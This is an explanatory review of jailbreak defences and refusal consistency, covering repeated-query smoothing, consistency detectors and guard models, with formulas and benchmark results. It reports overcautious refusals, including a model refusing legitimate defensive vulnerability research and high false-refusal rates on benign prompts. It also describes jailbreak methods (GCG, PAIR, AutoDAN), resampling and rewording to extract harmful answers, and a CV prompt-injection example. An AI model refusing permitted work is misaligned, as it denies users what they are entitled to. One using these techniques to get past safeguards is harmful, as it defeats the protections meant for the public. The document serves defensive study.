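# Refusal consistency and guard models as defences against jailbreaks

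## Refusals, jailbreaks and how much a model's refusals vary

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies release most such models as assistants that answer questions and carry out instructions. Before release, developers train the model to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computer systems, and a response that declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain an odd string of characters that a filter could remove. A semantic jailbreak is written in fluent, ordinary language, so it has no such string to filter out. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it.

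Developers respond to jailbreaks by training the model further and by adding defences that leave it unchanged. Some of these defences send the model a request several times, either altering the prompt or resampling the response, and treat inconsistent refusals as a sign of attack. Others use separate classifiers, called guard models, to check the model's inputs and outputs. Refusals also vary when there is no attack. Repeated-query defences must distinguish attacks from this ordinary variation, which is also a large part of the case for using guard models.

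### One request through a defended system

In a chat service with input and output guards, the input guard reads the user's prompt first. If it classifies the prompt as a breach of the service's policy, the service returns a block notice and the target model (the language model that the defences protect) doesn't run. Otherwise the target model receives the prompt and either complies or writes a refusal. The output guard then reads the response and can withhold it. A block notice, a refusal and a withheld response can look much the same to the user.

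*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals that the models wrote. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless requests that look risky, to six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A refusal rate that counts blocks and written refusals together mixes mechanisms that behave differently, because a follow-up message can change what the model writes next but cannot lift a classifier block.

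In a repeated-querying defence, the service makes several perturbed copies of the prompt (changed at random or paraphrased), sends each one to the target model and compares the responses before it releases anything. A smoothing defence answers according to the majority outcome over the copies, while a consistency detector flags the prompt when the responses disagree. Ten copies require roughly ten runs of the target model, whereas a guard adds one pass through a classifier that is often much smaller. An attacker can also query the service repeatedly, and needs only one of the attempts to work.

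### Success rates, false refusals and base rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer. In practice researchers often allow several tries per request and count the request as broken if any try works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this version out. For n requests, with up to K responses each and a judge J that labels every response 1 (harmful) or 0:

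ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that J labels 1) / n

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge and the number of tries as well as on the attack, so readers need to know both before comparing ASRs from different papers. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three open-weight models. One translation-based attack had a mean ASR of 96.0% when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a second language model had to rate the answer as specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 responses had only translated the request back into English.

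The false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks or refuses, varies widely with subject and phrasing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on prompts from biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the trials in the benign tier, though that tier held only 12 prompts with five trials each. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the benchmark's trials under one framing and 86.7% under another.

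A low false refusal rate can still mean that most alarms are wrong, because attacks are rare. Take a million prompts of which one in a thousand is an attack, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 1% of 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990. Of 10,890 flags, 900 are right, or about 8%. In general, with a share a of attacks, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

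share of flags that are right = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)

Catching more attacks hardly helps here, since even a detector that caught every attack would be right in only 9% of its flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that figure to 47%. A second detector of the same quality, run only on what the first one flagged, would leave 810 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. This last figure depends on the strong assumption that the two detectors make their errors independently. The effect of false alarms also depends on what a flag does. Ten thousand wrong flags would only add to the computing bill if each triggered a second check, but they would leave ten thousand users without an answer if each blocked a prompt.

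### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, and draws a token at random using those probabilities. A number called the random seed fixes the sequence of draws. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding.

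The first few tokens of a response largely determine whether it becomes a refusal. As a simplified case, suppose that only two openings are possible and that the refusing one scores 3.9 higher than the complying one. The probability of the complying opening is then 1/(1 + e^3.9), or about 2%, at temperature 1 and about 0.04% at temperature 0.5. Someone who tests this prompt once will almost certainly record a refusal at either temperature, and cannot tell from that result which probability applies.

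Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, directly measured how much models' refusals vary. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its October 2026 revision. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak added, to four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A prompt's Safety Stability Index is the share of a model's 20 responses that have the most common label, so 1.0 means full agreement. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

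Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different labels, though most of these still had a clear majority label. Highly unstable prompts, with an index between 0.4 and 0.6, made up 7.9% of the total. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen thinks the likely cause of the changes at temperature 0 is rounding in the graphics processors, which can differ from run to run when a server handles requests in batches. Under greedy decoding, only 17.6% of Qwen 2.5's responses matched word for word across seeds.

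Some of this instability comes from the judge and the labels. When Larsen kept only responses on which two judge models agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the four-model average from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure matters more for security because it covers the prompts with which a model fully complied sometimes but not always.

The instability also varies by subject. In the part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, 112 requests for copyrighted text had a mean index of 0.568, while 15 requests about self-harm had a mean of 0.990. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the groups are rough. Refusals probably vary more for copyright because it is unclear what counts as harm there. A consistency detector that looks for disagreement would have found plenty of it in this study, even though none of the 876 prompts contained a jailbreak.

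Larsen then asked how reliable a single test is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response agreed with the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. At a fixed temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 90.3% at temperature 1. To exceed 97% agreement, a tester needs one sample at temperature 0, three at a low temperature, or ten when pooling across temperatures, where three samples reach only about 95%. These percentages slightly overstate the reliability of small samples, because each sample is also one of the 20 it is compared with.

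There is less evidence on the leading commercial models, which are far larger than models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, but it also suggests that refusals vary between runs. For every prompt outside the harmful tier that one of the six commercial models had refused, Jordan drew four new replies from that model at the provider's default settings. In 399 of about 4,500 such pairs of model and prompt, roughly 9%, the new replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. This is a minimum, because the count leaves out pairs where the model complied in all four new replies after first refusing. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models rate pseudo-scientific claims, found that GPT-5.1 Chat refused one prompt in 6 of 20 runs, and a later snapshot refused it in 3 of 20. Even at temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused it in some runs and not in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused the same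 prompt in all 15 runs through its website but in none through the API.

### The same request in other words

Changing a prompt's wording is a separate source of variation from changing the seed or temperature, and it matters especially for defences that paraphrase prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. They took 2,000 seed prompts from existing collections of harmless but risky-looking requests and generated five paraphrases of each. Automatic filters checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning, changed the wording and fell in a middle band of risk scores. They ran the resulting corpus of about 10,000 prompts, called ParaGuard, through nine models at temperature 0.

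They propose three metrics in addition to the false refusal rate. For each refused prompt, they find the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning and score each pair as a weighted sum: 0.4 times the difference between the tokens' internal representations, 0.1 times the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, and 0.5 times the difference in perplexity, which measures how improbable a whole text is under the model. The prompt's confusion index is the average score over the five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

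| Model | False refusal rate | Mean confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% |

Anonto and colleagues stress the comparison between Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Both refuse just under 5% of these harmless prompts, yet 204 of Mistral's 499 refusals pass the 0.75 threshold and only 2 of Qwen's 500 do. The difference is real, but the threshold exaggerates it. All the mean indices lie between 0.67 and 0.76, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04, so the threshold turns a modest difference in means into a hundredfold difference in rates. The index also grows with how differently the model processes two similar prompts, which is not quite the same as counting contradictions. The share of paraphrase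 groups with a split verdict would be a plainer measure, but it is not among the three metrics.

For Mistral 7B, 59.4% of refusals to low-risk close paraphrases passed the threshold, compared with 27.8% of those to risky-looking prompts with little word overlap. This suggests that refusals are least coherent for the most innocent requests, but the two percentages are based on only about 32 and 18 refusals.

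In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested larger models on 300 requests ranging from safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Behaviour was consistent across wordings 87% to 89% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and 75% of the time for GPT-5.2. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that models are rarely split evenly between refusing and complying. I would not rely on that inference, because with three wordings the share refused can only be none, a third, two thirds or all, so the 40% to 60% range was bound to be nearly empty.

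*Project Glasswing* (May 2026), a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes inconsistent refusals by Mythos Preview, a model with strong skills in finding software flaws. Anthropic had given Cloudflare access to the model without the additional safeguards of its generally available models, and Cloudflare ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model still sometimes refused. It declined to research vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, and its answer changed when the engineers framed the request differently. Cloudflare gives no counts, and the refused requests were for legitimate defensive work. Cloudflare concludes that the model's own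 refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that a generally available model with such skills needs further safeguards.

### What happens when the attacker asks again

Variation gives a defender something to detect, and it gives an attacker a reason to resend the prompt. If a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one answer in 100 tries is

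1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

At 2% per try, an even chance of success takes 35 tries. The formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K for K tries, holds for one request with a fixed probability p, but not for an average over many requests. If a model always answered 2% of harmful requests and never answered the others, its ASR would still be 2% after a hundred tries at each request. The danger of repeated tries therefore depends on whether compliance is spread across many requests or concentrated in a few.

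In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that models gave harmful answers to many more requests when sampled repeatedly. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 1. With a single greedy response, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples it had given at least one to 74.0%. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples, as Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B until about a thousand samples per request and less safe after that.

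A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way as a model's. With this many attempts per request, one false positive per 10,000 refusals would alone produce a "harmful answer" for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% under the same judge suggests that the actual error rate was well below one in 10,000, but some of the rise may still come from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues saw how large the judge's effect can be when they asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. All 50 requests counted as broken when the test was the absence of refusal phrases, and half did under the stricter judge. Even half is a lot, because the model had complied with no requests by either measure when given each one in the main benchmark once without a jailbreak.

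An attacker would rarely need thousands of tries on the prompts a model refuses least reliably. Larsen found at least one fully compliant response among the 20 sampled for 454 pairs of model and prompt, about 13% of the total. For these pairs, the median expected number of tries to get the first one was two. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which drew 100 samples for each prompt at each temperature, found harmful responses at every temperature tested and warns that three or fewer samples can miss them. Rewording a request helps the attacker further. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in eight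 million to 0.28 with the worst wording.

An output guard makes an attacker less likely to succeed, but enough tries can still get past it. Suppose the guard catches 90% of harmful answers, independently on each try. The chance of success then falls from 2% to 0.2% per try, and from 87% to 18% over 100 tries. Over 1,000 tries, it rises to 86%. But by then the guard would have stopped about 18 harmful answers to the same user, which gives the service grounds to suspend the account, provided it keeps count and the attacker has not spread the tries over many accounts.

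## SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies of the prompt

Repeated queries can help the defender as well as the attacker. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the first smoothing defences against jailbreaks. It adapts randomised smoothing, an image-recognition technique that classifies noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote over the results, so that small malicious changes to the picture lose their effect.

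Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM mainly to counter greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds a string of odd characters, or suffix, to the end of a harmful request. GCG needs access to a model's weights and about 256,000 queries per suffix. It succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B and 51% of requests to Llama 2 7B, two open-weight chat models of 2023. But the suffixes were fragile. When the researchers changed a random 10% of a suffix's characters, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change.

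### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has three settings: the number of copies N, the share q of characters to change, and a voting threshold γ, normally one half. For each prompt, it takes these steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the target model.
3. Have a judge label each response 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't.
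4. Set the vote to 1 if the share of responses labelled 1 is above γ, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Return a response picked at random from those whose label matches the vote.

The changes can be swaps (characters replaced in scattered places), insertions, or a patch (a run of adjacent characters replaced). They can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the position of the suffix, if there is one, is unknown.

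Step 5 returns a "jailbroken" response when the vote is 1, but the judge in the GCG experiments was a list of refusal phrases, so a label of 1 only meant that the model had not refused. A harmless question gets mostly 1s and is therefore answered. With such a judge, SmoothLLM does not assess harm itself and relies on the target model to refuse once the suffix stops working. If the judge could reliably recognise harm, the service could use it as an output guard and withhold the harmful responses.

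### When the vote helps

To calculate how often the defence succeeds, Robey and colleagues assume that suffixes are k-unstable. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails when at least k of its characters differ from the original and works when fewer do. Let α be the probability that the changes to one copy break the attack. The copies are independent draws, so the number of copies on which the attack fails follows a binomial distribution. The probability of a successful defence is

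DSP = Σ (t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, at least three must defeat the attack. If α = 0.8, the terms for three, four and five copies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. If α = 0.2, the sum is only 0.06. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is likelier on a single copy, so it makes a weak perturbation worse than no vote at all.

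Under k-instability, α depends on how many changes land in the suffix. Take a prompt of m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let M be the number of characters that the defence swaps. Then

α = Σ (i from k to min(M, m_S)) [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · β(i)

The bracket is the probability that exactly i of the M swaps fall in the suffix, and β(i) is the probability that at least k of those i replacements differ from the original characters. The paper has C(M, i) where the formula above has C(m_S, i). This looks like a mistake, since there are C(m_S, i) ways to choose i of the suffix's m_S characters.

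A small change in q can have a large effect on α. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose k = 8. At q = 5%, the defence swaps eight characters, so all eight must be in the suffix to break the attack, and α is about 0.01. At q = 10%, it swaps sixteen, and α is about 0.80. A vote over five copies then stops the attack 94% of the time, whereas at q = 5% it would almost never stop it.

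Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a condition that applies to any smoothing defence, whatever it does to the copies. The defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For 95% success with ten copies, this requires an α of 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum reaches 95% at an α of about 0.70, so their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The required α approaches one half as N grows, and if α is below one half, adding many copies makes failure more certain. For semantic jailbreaks, α goes towards zero because changing a few characters barely affects their meaning. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) argue in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the vote then returns the same outcome as the undefended model.

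The vote also affects harmless prompts, making refusals more consistent but not more correct. If the model refuses 20% of the altered copies of a harmless request, a vote over five copies results in a refusal 6% of the time. If the model refuses 80% of them, the vote results in a refusal 94% of the time.

The success probability applies to one submission, but an attacker can resubmit the same prompt and get a new set of random copies. With α = 0.8 and N = 5, each try succeeds about 6% of the time, so the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within twelve tries.

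### The original experiments

With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies and q = 10%, swaps cut the rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Two copies help partly because a tie counts as a refusal, so the attack has to work on both.

For some of the headline results, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and reported the best combination, which makes the defence look better. A separate comparison fixed N at 10 and q at 5%. It included PAIR, an attack that needs only query access and uses a second language model to write the jailbreak in fluent prose. It also included a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts whose text is too improbable.

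| Attack | Defence | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

The perplexity filter was as good as SmoothLLM against GCG and doesn't need ten runs of the target model. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, lowering the average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter lowered it to 36%. But nearly half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still worked against SmoothLLM. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would respond to the same attacks or to garbled text.

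The judge also distorted some results. With few copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes produced a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted this reply as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which the defence's random changes and hard vote don't provide, so they optimised suffixes against a smooth approximation of the defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is some evidence of robustness to GCG, though an attack that uses only queries doesn't need gradients.

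### The cost in queries and answer quality

If the copies run in parallel, the N queries for each prompt need not take N times as long as one. On Vicuna, going from two copies to ten raised the running time only from about 3.5 to 4.2 seconds. Lin and colleagues, however, tested their own smoothing method and recorded 0.7 seconds for one copy and 7.7 for ten.

Robey and colleagues point out that GCG takes between 90 minutes and two hours to find one suffix, so the attack requires far more computation than the defence. This comparison overstates the defender's advantage, because an attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, while the service has to process extra copies of every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless.

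Altered characters also make harmless questions harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, patches at q = 5% and 20 copies lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. With swaps and only two copies, Llama 2 scored 55.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The loss was greater on tasks that require following exact instructions. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut accuracy on such a benchmark from 61.6% to 31.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 63.2% to 44.0% for GPT-3.5.

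A variant that biases the vote toward refusal recovers most of this quality. It sets γ to (N − 1)/N, so a single refusal among the copies makes the vote 0, and it can return a response to the original prompt instead of to a damaged copy. The paper says it does this when the vote is 0, but that would give an attacker the jailbroken answer, so presumably the rule is meant for a vote of 1. Robey and colleagues report similar robustness to both attacks and no loss on the instruction benchmark. The strict threshold risks refusing borderline harmless prompts. If the model refuses each copy of a request 5% of the time, it will refuse at least one of ten copies 40% of the time.

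### Rewriting the prompt instead of corrupting it

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the vote but replaced the random character changes with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. Their method, SemanticSmooth, uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The target model does the rewriting itself, so each copy takes two runs of the model, plus the judge.

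Different rewrites work on different prompts. Spelling correction removes much of a GCG suffix but does little to a well-written PAIR prompt, while a summary may drop the fictional setting that made a PAIR prompt work. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose rewrites based on the prompt, rewarding it when the model refused attacks and answered harmless prompts correctly. They included GCG and PAIR attacks in the training data. The network learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. The defence is therefore partly an input classifier, since the network in effect learned to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

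The tests used 50 harmful requests and a third attack, AutoDAN, which refines hand-written jailbreaks automatically. Against attacks prepared on undefended Vicuna, SemanticSmooth with the trained network reduced success from 100% to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN. SmoothLLM with swaps stopped every GCG attack, but 46% of PAIR attacks and 56% of AutoDAN attacks succeeded. SmoothLLM also reduced quality much more. Vicuna's score for following instructions fell from 46.8% to 18.7% with SmoothLLM and to 44.2% with SemanticSmooth. Llama 2's score fell more than Vicuna's under SemanticSmooth, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

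Much of the improvement came from using the network to choose the rewrites. When they were chosen at random, 44% of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna succeeded, about as many as against SmoothLLM.

SemanticSmooth also did less well when the attacks ran directly against the defended model. In that test, it cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. Fluent attacks that can adjust to the rewrites are therefore still a serious threat.

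Some GCG suffixes apparently carry instructions that influence the model's response, and a good paraphrase may preserve them. Ji and colleagues showed people paraphrases of two GCG prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes, along with the model's response to one of the original prompts. The participants picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

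Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a somewhat newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their own method, DR-Smoothing, first corrupts each copy of the prompt and then rewrites it into normal text. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

| Defence on Qwen 2.5 7B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
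| Perplexity filter | 0% | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained network | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing, trained network | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

GCG attacks succeeded against SmoothLLM 12.0% of the time, compared with under 1% in the original result, so how fragile the suffixes are seems to depend on the model. DR-Smoothing, tested here by its own developers, did best of the smoothing defences against AutoDAN-Turbo, but more than a third of the attacks still worked.

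### A certificate that allows for exceptions

The formula for α guarantees a level of protection only if suffixes really are k-unstable. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this by changing increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They found no number of changes at which the attacks suddenly stopped working. Instead, the success rate after i changes closely followed a curve of the form

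ASR(i) = a · e^(−b·i) + c

They suggest that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change independently has a probability p of altering one of them, the attack still works after i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which falls exponentially as i grows. The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and had a higher c, as one would expect of an attack that relies on its meaning.

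In place of k-instability, they propose (k, ε)-instability: once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The vote formula stays the same, but the guaranteed value of α becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall in the suffix)

The original assumption was too optimistic above the threshold k because it set ε to zero, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra's analysis shows that the guarantee weakens as ε rises. They call the assumption overly conservative, but this is true only below k, where it ignores the chance that the changes break the attack. They also derive a tighter bound that uses the fitted curve to account for that chance.

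The SmoothLLM paper gives the example of an organisation that wants at least 95% protection against GCG on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps, 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, first falls below 0.05 at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence swaps 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters. At least six swaps fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. According to the paper, ten copies are typically sufficient, but its own formula gives a success probability of about 98.6% with three, which already meets the 95% target.

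That figure depends on what the 5% means. The definition applies to a single suffix, which must fail on at least 95% of sufficiently altered copies, but the curve pools success rates over many attacks. A pooled rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works 5% of the time, so the vote nearly eliminates the risk. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty always works, and adding copies would not stop those suffixes. Ruling this out would require measuring ε for each suffix.

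A service also can't certify an ε below the floor c, whatever k it chooses. For patches on Llama 2, the fitted floor was about 4.3%, so a service that used patches could not certify an ε of 1%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they had to fit the curve separately for each combination of model, attack and type of change. A service therefore needs samples of an attack before it can certify any protection against it.

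## JailGuard: flagging prompts whose answers disagree

A consistency detector treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of an attack, whereas SmoothLLM's vote discards it. Suppose a service sends eight slightly altered copies of a prompt to the target model, which complies with seven and refuses one. SmoothLLM's normal vote would release an answer. A consistency detector would flag the prompt, on the theory that small changes seldom alter the answer to a harmless question but often break an attack.

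*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a detector for text and images. The paper first appeared in December 2023, and the figures below come from the 2025 journal version. JailGuard also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. A line hidden in a CV, for example, could make a screening program recommend the candidate. JailGuard compares the content of the answers instead of counting refusals, because the answer to an injected prompt contains no refusal and may contain nothing harmful.

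### From eight answers to one score

JailGuard has 18 ways of altering a prompt, eight for text and ten for images. Six of the text changes are random: replacing, inserting or deleting characters, adding punctuation, substituting synonyms, and translating the prompt into another language and back. The other two insert or replace characters at five times the usual rate in the three sentences whose words recur most often in the prompt, because many jailbreaks repeat the details of a long role-play. The image changes include flips, rotation, cropping, a small black mask, blurring and several colour changes.

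For each prompt, JailGuard takes these steps:

1. Make eight altered copies and send each one to the target model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).
3. Compute the cosine similarity S(i, j) of every pair of answers, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction.
4. Divide each answer's row of similarities by its sum, so that the row Q_i adds up to 1 like a probability distribution.
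5. Compare every two rows by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(i, j) = Σ_k Q_i(k) · ln(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)), which is 0 if the rows are identical.
6. Flag the prompt if any D(i, j) reaches the threshold θ, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

Step 6 uses the largest divergence, so a single odd answer can be enough to flag a prompt. Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth is a refusal. If the refusal has a similarity of 0.6 to the others, the largest divergence is about 0.065 and JailGuard flags the prompt. At a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.012 and the prompt passes. The cut-off is a similarity of about 0.75. Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so two long answers on the same subject can exceed that similarity even if one declines the request.

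If the changes break the jailbreak in every copy, the model refuses them all and the divergence is low. JailGuard therefore also flags any prompt whose eight answers all contain stock refusal phrases.

No single alteration worked well against every attack. Random character changes had little effect on long role-play prompts. Synonyms and translation disrupted those prompts more, but they also changed the meaning of harmless ones, and with synonyms alone JailGuard passed only 72.5% of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an optimisation tool to find a good mixture. In that mixture, each copy of a text prompt has a 52% chance of targeted insertion, a 24% chance of added punctuation and a 24% chance of translation. Each copy of an image has a 34% chance of rotation, a 45% chance of blurring and a 21% chance of a reduction in colour levels.

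### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,000 items: 4,000 text attacks, 400 image attacks and 6,600 harmless prompts. The attacks covered 15 types, and half the text attacks were prompt injections. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the text prompts, and MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts images, answered the rest. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded against these models. For one jailbreak method, 2 of 300 prompts remained.

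The JailGuard paper compares its method with 12 other defences. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the defence flags.

| Defence | Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, combined policy | Text | 86.1% | 80.6% | 86.1% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | Text | 74.3% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Language model as classifier | Text | 72.6% | 60.9% | 87.8% |
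| Perplexity filter | Text | 43.2% | 41.3% | 99.4% |
| JailGuard, combined policy | Images | 82.9% | 74.0% | 88.3% |
| Best other defence for images | Images | 70.7% | 82.4% | 34.0% |

JailGuard's lead over SmoothLLM partly reflects the choice of attacks. SmoothLLM looks for refusals, which a failed prompt injection doesn't normally produce, so it was unlikely to work on half of the text attacks. The baseline for accuracy is also high, since a program that called every prompt harmless would score 60%. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold and the policy on 70% of the data, then reported results on the whole dataset. JailGuard would probably do somewhat worse on attacks it had not been tuned for, as they warn.

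False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using JailGuard. It flagged 13.8% of harmless text prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 0.6% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Some false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as one for group chat names, which a model answers differently each time even when the prompt stays the same.

Extra copies catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. In a smaller test, recall on text rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, while accuracy for most of the alterations peaked between 6 and 14 copies. A harmless question is more likely to get an unusually worded answer when there are more answers. For a question about which pole Antarctica is at, one correct but rambling answer raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

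With eight copies, a check used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. It took one to two seconds if the copies ran in parallel. For MiniGPT-4, the parallel copies needed 3.95 GB of memory on top of the model's 15.7 GB. On 100 attacks, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 to answer the copies raised detection by 2 to 13 percentage points, at more than twice the price.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one adaptive test, with 200 attacks designed to mislead the scoring of sentences. Detection with targeted replacement fell from 90% to 84%, still slightly above the 80% for random replacement. This tests only one component of JailGuard, and an attacker could adapt more directly by using a jailbreak that still works on the altered copies of the prompt.

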